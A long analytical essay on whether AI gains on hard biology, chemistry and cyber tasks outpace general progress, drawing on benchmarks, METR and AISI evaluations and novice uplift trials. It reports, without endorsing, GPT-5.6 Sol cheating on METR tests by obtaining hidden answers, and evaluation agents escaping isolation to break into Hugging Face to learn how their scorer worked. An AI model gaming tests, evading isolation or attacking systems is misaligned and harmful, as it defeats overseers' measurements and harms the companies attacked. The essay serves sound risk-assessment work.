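The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, scored 82.6% on the questions experts could solve and 30% on the ones they couldn't. Anthropic reports solid improvement across generations and says Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stronger models solved significant fractions of the hard set. These results support the claim that gains reach hard tasks, but in ordinary bioinformatics rather than weapons-related work.

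Success on the hard questions was much less reliable. Anthropic let Mythos Preview analyse how often earlier Claude models solved the same question in five attempts. Of the questions Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% of the easier ones at least four times. It solved 44% of the hard ones at least four times, and another 44% only once or twice.

Those percentages are based on very few questions. Opus 4.6 scored no higher than Mythos Preview's 30% on the 23 hard questions. The only counts that fit both this limit and the percentages are nine questions solved at least once, with four solved reliably and four solved only once or twice. The 95% interval for the share of solved questions that were solved reliably runs from about 14% to 79%. The drop in reliability is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

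An analyst's count of gains depends on how many successful attempts are required. If one success in five attempts is enough, Opus 4.6 solved nine questions that the experts had failed to solve, but that number falls to four if at least four successes are required. Gains on hazardous tasks could shrink in the same way, so a finding that models can now do a task should include how often they succeed.

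LifeSciBench is a much larger set of 750 hard tasks, written by 173 scientists and covering everyday research and drug development. The tasks include interpreting conflicting evidence, planning experiments and deciding whether a treatment is promising. Each task has its own grading criteria, about 25 on average, and a response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points.

OpenAI and Tacit Labs, which developed the benchmark, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind, which specialises in biology. GPT-Rosalind did best and passed 36.1% of the time. On 261 tasks, even the best model passed less than 20% of the time, and on 171 of those, no model passed at all.

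Faulty tasks may explain some of the failures, but probably not most. In a separate review by 453 experts, reviewers agreed in 96.6% of ratings that the task was useful for evaluating models. Even if 3.4% of the tasks were faulty and every model failed all of them, they would account for only about 26 of the 171 failures.

There are many difficult biology tasks that nobody selected for their danger. Liu, Ho and colleagues tested only recent models, so their results don't show how much models have improved on these tasks. Running two older generations of models on LifeSciBench would make it a useful source of comparison tasks for dual-use benchmarks, at least where the subjects match.

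Newer models don't always score higher on hard scientific tasks. *FrontierScience* (2026) covers physics, chemistry and biology, with one set of questions in the style of international olympiads and another that resembles research. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 76% on the olympiad set. On the research set, GPT-5.2 scored 25%, the same as the earlier GPT-5.

These models are now several generations old, and equal averages could hide gains on some tasks and losses on others, but the result is still a useful warning. If GPT-5.2 had gained on dual-use biology over the same period, its flat score on hard research tasks would have suggested something more than general progress. An equally small gain on dual-use biology would have counted against the idea that recent improvements fall mainly on hard tasks. Settling the question would require testing the same two models on both kinds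 of task.

### Chemistry

There is less evidence for chemistry than for biology. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem, its set of 600 dual-use questions about subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. The models generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop.

Based on these figures, many of the questions still seem informative. A model at 67% answers about 100 more questions correctly than a model at 50%, so at least that many distinguish the two. The number could be much higher, because the weaker model may solve some questions that the stronger one fails. The best model also still gets a third of the questions wrong, though some of those questions may be faulty.

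DualChem has two advantages for measuring future gains. Scale keeps the questions private, so newer models are less likely to have seen them. Models also answered most of the questions even when they recognised a possible dual use, so refusals may distort the scores less than in SecureBio's tests.

The published results don't compare model generations, and there is no set of equally hard but harmless chemistry questions. The results therefore support the claim that informative dual-use tasks remain, but provide no evidence that recent gains are concentrated on them. Scale could partly test whether they are by using the experts' severity ratings. It could group the questions by older models' scores, then check whether, within each group, newer models improved more on the questions rated more severe.

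Until someone does this, the best evidence on gains in hazardous chemistry is the comparison of older and newer flagship models in *FUSE*, whose hazard-specific questions are mostly about chemistry. Those unmatched results count against a large concentration of gains across all developers, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

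## What cybersecurity and long-task benchmarks show

Cybersecurity and software benchmarks often record how long skilled people take on each task. These times measure difficulty independently of the models' results, so analysts can use them to choose the hard tasks and then use the models' results to measure gains.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Benchmarks measure human completion time in different ways. Cybench, the set of 40 cybersecurity exercises, uses first solve time, the time the fastest human team took. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The geometric mean gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. A one-hour Cybench task may be harder than a one-hour METR task, because even the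 fastest team needed an hour to solve the Cybench task.

Either measure can misstate how difficult a task is. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, expect first solve time to be noisy, partly because a tedious task can take a long time without being technically hard. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the work than someone who does it every day. Counting only successful attempts could make the times too short, because it leaves out people who gave up and might have needed much longer.

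To calculate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to human time. We can write it as:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time *t* doubles. The formula resembles the two-parameter version of item response theory, with log *t* as the difficulty and log *h* as the ability. But the difficulty comes from human completion times instead of being estimated from the response matrix, and the slope varies by model instead of by task.

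Suppose a model has a horizon of ten hours and β is 0.6. It has a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task, 65% for a five-hour task and 35% for a 20-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about two hours. These task lengths measure how long people take, not how long the model works. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

A longer horizon produces larger gains on long tasks even if nothing special has happened at the hard end. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 293 and 719 minutes. If both models had a β of 0.6, the formula would predict:

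| Human time | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 88% | 94% | 6 points |
| 7 hours | 42% | 61% | 19 points |
| 30 hours | 17% | 31% | 14 points |

A rising horizon is therefore not evidence of unusual gains on hard tasks. To test for such gains, an analyst would have to check whether the newer model succeeds more often on the longest tasks than its own curve predicts.

### How well human time predicts difficulty for models

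Across a wide range of tasks, the time people need is a good guide to how hard a task is for models. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, including Cybench. They had results for 51% of the model-task pairs. For METR's tasks, a straight line relating estimated difficulty to the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

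Researchers can use the line to estimate human times for tasks that nobody has timed from the models' results alone. Liu and colleagues used this method and found that the 50% time horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are only partly independent because Liu and colleagues used METR's human times to calibrate the line.

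Predictions for single tasks can still be far off. If one standard deviation of human times in a benchmark is a factor of ten, a line that explains 81% of the variation has a typical error of a factor of 2.7. METR's tasks range from single computer operations to research projects that take many hours, and this wide range makes a strong overall relationship easier to find. The relationship could be much weaker among tasks of similar length, including the longest ones.

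METR's results for GPT-5 show that task length can be a weak predictor of whether a model succeeds on a given task. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the model solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, only about 3% of the tasks would have produced the same result all six times.

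An AI model that solves a task with a 40-minute first solve time may therefore fail one with a shorter time. This matters for risk models such as the one Murray and colleagues built, which uses the hardest task an AI model solves as a proxy for its overall capability and assumes that it can also solve all the easier ones.

Equal ratios of human time don't always represent equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with log human time. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

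*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, so most of that tenfold rise fell within the flat stretch. Later increases probably required more improvement in ability for each doubling of the time horizon. If so, the recent acceleration in METR's time horizons understates how much progress in ability has sped up.

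Nobody has found a simple rule for which tasks models do unusually well on. One analyst had GPT-5.4 grade the tasks in METR's two main collections on about 25 properties, such as whether a task resembled common training material, needed new ideas or let the model check its score easily. The analyst then compared four recent models' success rates with the rates predicted by their time-horizon curves.

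The effects were small and the uncertainty was wide. Of the three properties the analyst had named in advance as most promising, one had the opposite effect to the one expected. Among the others, only whether a task could be solved with known approaches had a significant effect, and it was barely significant on only one of three measures. The analyst still believes that models are much better at some kinds of task than others, and attributes the weak results mostly to the method and the data. For example, all the tasks can be graded automatically, so the analysis couldn't compare them with tasks that can't be.

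### Scores on Cybench and BountyBench

Cybench scores rose quickly between 2024 and 2025. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the 40 tasks (5 tasks) in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini each solved about 20% (about 8 tasks), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 55% and 60% (22 to 24 tasks).

Cybench's first solve times range from under five minutes to more than 24 hours, so it could be a good test of whether gains concentrate on hard tasks. But the averages don't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's additional successes were mostly on tasks with longer first solve times, or which tasks the models solved last. BRIDGE can't provide this information for the hardest tasks, because Liu and colleagues left out Cybench tasks that no model had solved.

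BountyBench comes closer to real security work. Models have to detect, exploit or patch 40 real vulnerabilities from company programmes that pay people to report security flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5% of the tasks, compared with about 20% on Cybench. OpenAI's o3, working through a coding tool, solved 12.5%. BountyBench therefore had many more unsolved tasks than Cybench in 2025, although some of them could have been faulty.

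We can't tell from those scores whether real flaws are harder than exercises that take people the same amount of time, because BountyBench has no reliable human measure of difficulty. Murray and colleagues found that the payment for a task, for example, didn't always match its difficulty. They had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, such as by estimating how long each would take a person or by repeatedly removing the easiest remaining task. They combined the four rankings by adding up points for each task's position, and compared part of the result with a cybersecurity expert's ranking. The combined ranking could work as a rough ordering, but the language model may have made the same mistakes in all four.

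### The UK AI Security Institute's results

AISI runs two kinds of cyber test. One is a suite of self-contained exercises, which AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses to calculate time horizons. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the exercises and used expert estimates for the rest. The other kind, called a cyber range, simulates a whole attack on a small company network. AISI has only two ranges, so it doesn't use them to calculate horizons.

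For the exercises, AISI uses an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) per task. Under these conditions, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. METR's 50% horizons are much longer, but they can't be compared directly with AISI's because the success rates, tasks and computing budgets all differ.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the slower rate, the horizon would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the faster rate almost sixfold. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so the trend didn't depend on any single model.

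Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The exercises are too easy to settle the question. Only six take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

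Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit allows comparisons between models, but it probably hides some of the newest models' gains, since AISI found that recent models benefit most from larger budgets.

AISI reports improvement at every difficulty level, not only on the hardest exercises. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an average success rate of 50% on apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. These tasks were easy for experts but hard for the models of the time, so whether the gains fell on "hard" tasks depends on whether we define difficulty by people's performance or by older models' results.

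The cyber ranges show more clearly what new models can do that earlier ones could not. Mythos Preview's six completions of the 32-step network attack, mentioned in the first section, came from a newer version of the model that AISI reported on in May. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

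These are clear gains on hard tasks, but ten attempts are too few to rank Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with confidence. Two models with the same 45% chance of completing the attack would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time.

Small improvements in reliability also compound over an attack this long. With 32 equally hard, independent steps, raising the success rate per step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. AISI records how many steps each model completes, which can show progress before a model finishes the whole attack.

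A simulated attack is more clearly linked to harm than an isolated exercise, but the ranges leave out important obstacles. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI is developing harder ranges with active defences.

### Why METR's horizons no longer separate the best models

METR's suite of software tasks has run into the same problem. In January, METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. After METR corrected a calculation error in March, its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

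METR can find the upper limit of a model's ability only if its suite has enough tasks that the model fails. Lee notes that Opus 4.6 could solve some of the suite's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence to rule out a much longer time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times humans take on long tasks are more often estimated than measured.

METR later estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model solved three of those five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on tasks of that length would be about 15% to 95%.

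Cheating is another problem. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or breaks the task's rules instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

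The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts, as Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

At one doubling every four months, the lowest and highest estimates are about 18 months of progress apart. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model's ability, because it may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the ones METR most needs.

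METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, were also close, at 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0 for GPT-5.5.

METR has since moved towards other kinds of test. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a competition in training a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

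METR's November update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

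### Whether hard-task gains are larger in cybersecurity

The doubling times don't suggest that AI is improving faster at cybersecurity than at other software work. AISI applied its method to METR's 80% time horizons and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, compared with 4.7 months for its own cyber tasks. Changing one model in the cyber analysis could remove this difference. METR's suite also includes some cyber tasks, so the two figures don't fully separate cybersecurity from other software work.

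The results for the newest models in AISI's May analysis are weak evidence of a larger jump in cyber than in software. Mythos Preview was well above AISI's cyber trend, while including it in METR's data shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. But Mythos Preview had reached the limits of both test suites, so neither result shows how much it improved on tasks that take people several days.

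Gains on long tasks are also large in AI research, where the aim is not to attack anything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents completed research tasks on their own in March and October 2026. The last two columns express the same gains in percentage points and in log-odds:

| Estimated human time | March | October | Gain in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
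| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 1.0 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 1.3 |

The gains on shorter and longer tasks were about equal in percentage points, but somewhat larger on the longer tasks in log-odds. These figures are OpenAI's own estimates for work inside the company, and the mix of tasks may have changed as researchers learned what to give the agents. The agents' success rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

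As with the programming and mathematics measures in the previous section, the pattern may depend more on whether a computer can check the answer than on whether the task is dangerous. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, is harder to apply when success is unclear or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America. Many cyber exercises have a clear test of success. On Cybench, for example, the model must recover an exact string of text.

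The available results are therefore evidence of large gains on hard cyber tasks, but not of larger gains than in other work that a computer can check. A direct test would use the matched comparison from the previous section to pair cyber tasks with other software tasks that take people equally long and that older models solved equally often. METR's suite contains both kinds of task and METR publishes its raw data, so researchers could already try this for tasks of up to a few hours. The suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, which is too few to divide between the two groups.

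## Whether gains on these tasks carry over to real-world harm

A benchmark records only whether a model solved a task. For that ability to help someone cause harm, the person usually has to get through four further steps:

1. They have to obtain the help despite refusals and account checks.
2. They have to tell correct advice from wrong advice.
3. They have to carry out the advice, which in biology means working by hand in a laboratory.
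4. They have to get past the obstacles that the benchmark leaves out, such as acquiring materials and avoiding detection.

People who are able to cause harm also have to want to. Successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes this partly to how few people have both the motive and the expertise.

The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several companies' AI tools, including to design explosive devices. This doesn't show how much the tools added to what the militants could already do. A model can refuse less often after its release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model's answer rate on harmless prompts rose from about 37% to about 57% in early November, though most models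 changed little.

A gain in benchmark scores can lead to a smaller or larger gain in real-world outcomes. Suppose an older model gives correct advice 40% of the time and a newer one 80%, and the user catches and corrects half of the wrong advice. The user's chance of having correct advice rises from 70% to 90%, so doubling the score improves that chance by less than a third. But if a project depends on five separate pieces of advice, the chance of getting all five right more than triples, from 17% to 59%. Researchers have to watch people do the work to find out which effect dominates.

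### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants could largely get help without being blocked.

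The five tasks model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

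The main outcome, which the team chose in advance, was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI greatly reducing success or more than doubling it.

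The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded in cell culture with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment.

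Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. These 21 results are far from independent, because many of the steps follow one another and a group that leads at one step will tend to lead at the next.

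The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on an outcome this rare. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rate of 6.6% without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to a success rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly improve what novices could do in eight weeks, but weak evidence against a moderate effect.

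The setting was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, but they could work only during their sessions and couldn't ask anyone for help.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks. Their study, by Scale AI, SecureBio and others, tested two groups of novices on eight sets of tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on longer coding and problem-solving tasks. Each of them was assigned either AI or only the internet, and typically completed one task. They had up to 13 hours for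 the longest tasks. Participants with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds. The accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. The effect varied widely between tests:

| Test | Internet only | With AI |
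|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA fragment design, from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

AI made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the main research paper on the method, which they think removed much of the searching that AI could have helped with. They had also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

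Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the experts scored 22.2%. But these experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

AI alone usually did better than novices using it. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, AI alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The two were about equal on the pathogen test. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of the questions online, so the team stopped collecting data on that test early. This result is therefore poor evidence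 that novices with AI can do better than a model alone.

### Why both results can be right

Participants in the computer study could get full credit by copying a correct answer from the model, but those in the laboratory had to recognise a correct answer and be able to act on it. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so some of what novices needed may be easier to show than to describe. People in the AI group who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

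Part of the failure in the laboratory was digital, so it would be too simple to conclude that AI helps with digital work and fails at physical work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND, based on chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The reanalysis covered DNA assembly, where participants first had to choose the right fragments, which requires only a computer.

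In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many of those 56 had asked for several fragments, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

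The laboratory success rate was therefore 41% among people with a workable plan, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. Better advice might not have raised everyone to 41%, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, after the reanalysis, it is much harder to blame the low success rate on poor laboratory skills alone. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

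Zhang and colleagues tested models from the same period and found their largest gain on a related digital task, designing DNA fragments. Their participants could program and received a precisely written problem. The novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models did. Benchmark questions are carefully worded, so they would not reveal this weakness.

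This also suggests that people with some training could gain more than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, argues that basic university training in biology may help users ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but nearly all their participants were novices, so they could compare only a narrow range of experience.

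### What newer models may change

Both trials tested models from 2025, and several generations have followed. Companies launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, according to a post by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026).

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that held participants back, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Their finding is evidence about the quality of the models' advice, but how much more novices would achieve with it is still a prediction.

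Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial involving a 2026 model. Biologists with PhDs wrote significantly better protocols with AI than with the internet alone, although even the best protocols were not fully viable. Because this trial involved a different kind of user and assessed written protocols, it can't replace a repeat of the laboratory trial.

The newest models also struggle with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is a separate test from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, gave agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the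 relevant knowledge, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give.

These results come from a company's own preprint, with one run per task, and the intervals for both leading models span about 15 points. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks, partly to address a similar gap in existing tests, since benchmarks built from published figures may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday work.

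### When software can act directly

In cybersecurity, the model's output can itself be the attack. An agent can run a command, read the error message and try again without a person to judge its advice or carry it out, so we should expect test results to carry over to real-world harm more directly than in biology.

People can still benefit from AI's help, which RAND studied in a trial for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating systems and software vulnerabilities, half of them with AI, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The trial compares people at different skill levels, which the laboratory trial could barely do, but it can't measure what an AI agent could do on its own.

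An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence that these gains carry over to real-world harm. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. METR's investigation in August found that the attack began during a cyber evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

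The break-in shows that the kinds of abilities cyber tests measure can work against a real company, which AISI's undefended simulated networks couldn't establish. It also shows that an attack doesn't always need a person who intends harm.

We can't tell from this incident how often such attacks would succeed. We learned of it because the agents got in, and we don't know how many other companies could have kept them out. A small criminal group may also be unable to run hundreds of agents together. Breaking into a company is only one step towards large-scale harm, so a risk estimate would also need evidence about the later steps.

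Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he expects a comparable moment for AI and biology, possibly within a year. The Hugging Face attack is weak support for that forecast, because an agent can't grow a virus by running commands on someone else's server. The robot test in ABC-Bench suggests that automated laboratories could narrow this difference between cyberattacks and biology.

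### How developers decide without a direct measure

Developers have to choose safeguards before anyone knows how much harm a model would cause. When models scored below experts on biology tests, a company could use those scores to help rule out serious risk. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so METR argues that the scores are no longer enough. Companies also rely on small trials, expert judgement and precaution.

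Anthropic has used all three. According to Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI did notably better in its trials at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and this result contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its 2026 decisions on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, relied more on expert judgement. The laboratory trial has little bearing on that threshold, because its participants were novices and its tasks used established methods. METR wants trials with teams of experts but expects them to be substantially harder to run, partly because success in new research is harder to define.

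OpenAI sets its threshold for biological risk relative to the tools available in 2021, not last year's models. This is a sensible basis for safeguards, since a dangerous model needs them even if an earlier one was equally dangerous. But a model crossing the threshold is not evidence that risk has recently risen.

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had programmes that vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times. Vetting makes it harder for the wrong people to get help, so a company can introduce it without first working out how many of those people could have recognised good advice and carried it out.

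### Precaution and its critics

The argument for precaution is that unnecessary safeguards cost money and block some legitimate work, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Evidence from trials also arrives late. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR therefore recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgent. It accepts that a company might release a closed model during a trial if misuse is unlikely, because the company can tighten its safeguards later, which it could not do if it had published the model's weights.

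*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

The best reply is that only about 6% of all participants completed the core tasks, in a laboratory that supplied everything they needed. A real attacker would face further obstacles, which would reduce the effect of better laboratory skills. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. That increase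 is much smaller than the uplift, but it would still be serious.

People who think that benchmark gains overstate the risk can also point to failed predictions. Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results. A similar gap may exist among professional scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps them less in the laboratory.

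However, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it tested models that gave worse advice than today's. METR also warns that trials may underestimate what people could do in the real world, because participants may be slow to learn to use a model well and better tools may appear months after a model's release. Average results for novices are also an incomplete measure of the risk, which could come from a few unusually capable people.

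These are good reasons not to treat the trial as proof that current models are safe, but they don't show that the models are dangerous. Repeating the trial with 2026 models, more participants and some people with basic training would address most of the disagreement. METR suggests running such trials about every six months, and notes that adding another model costs little once researchers have recruited the participants.
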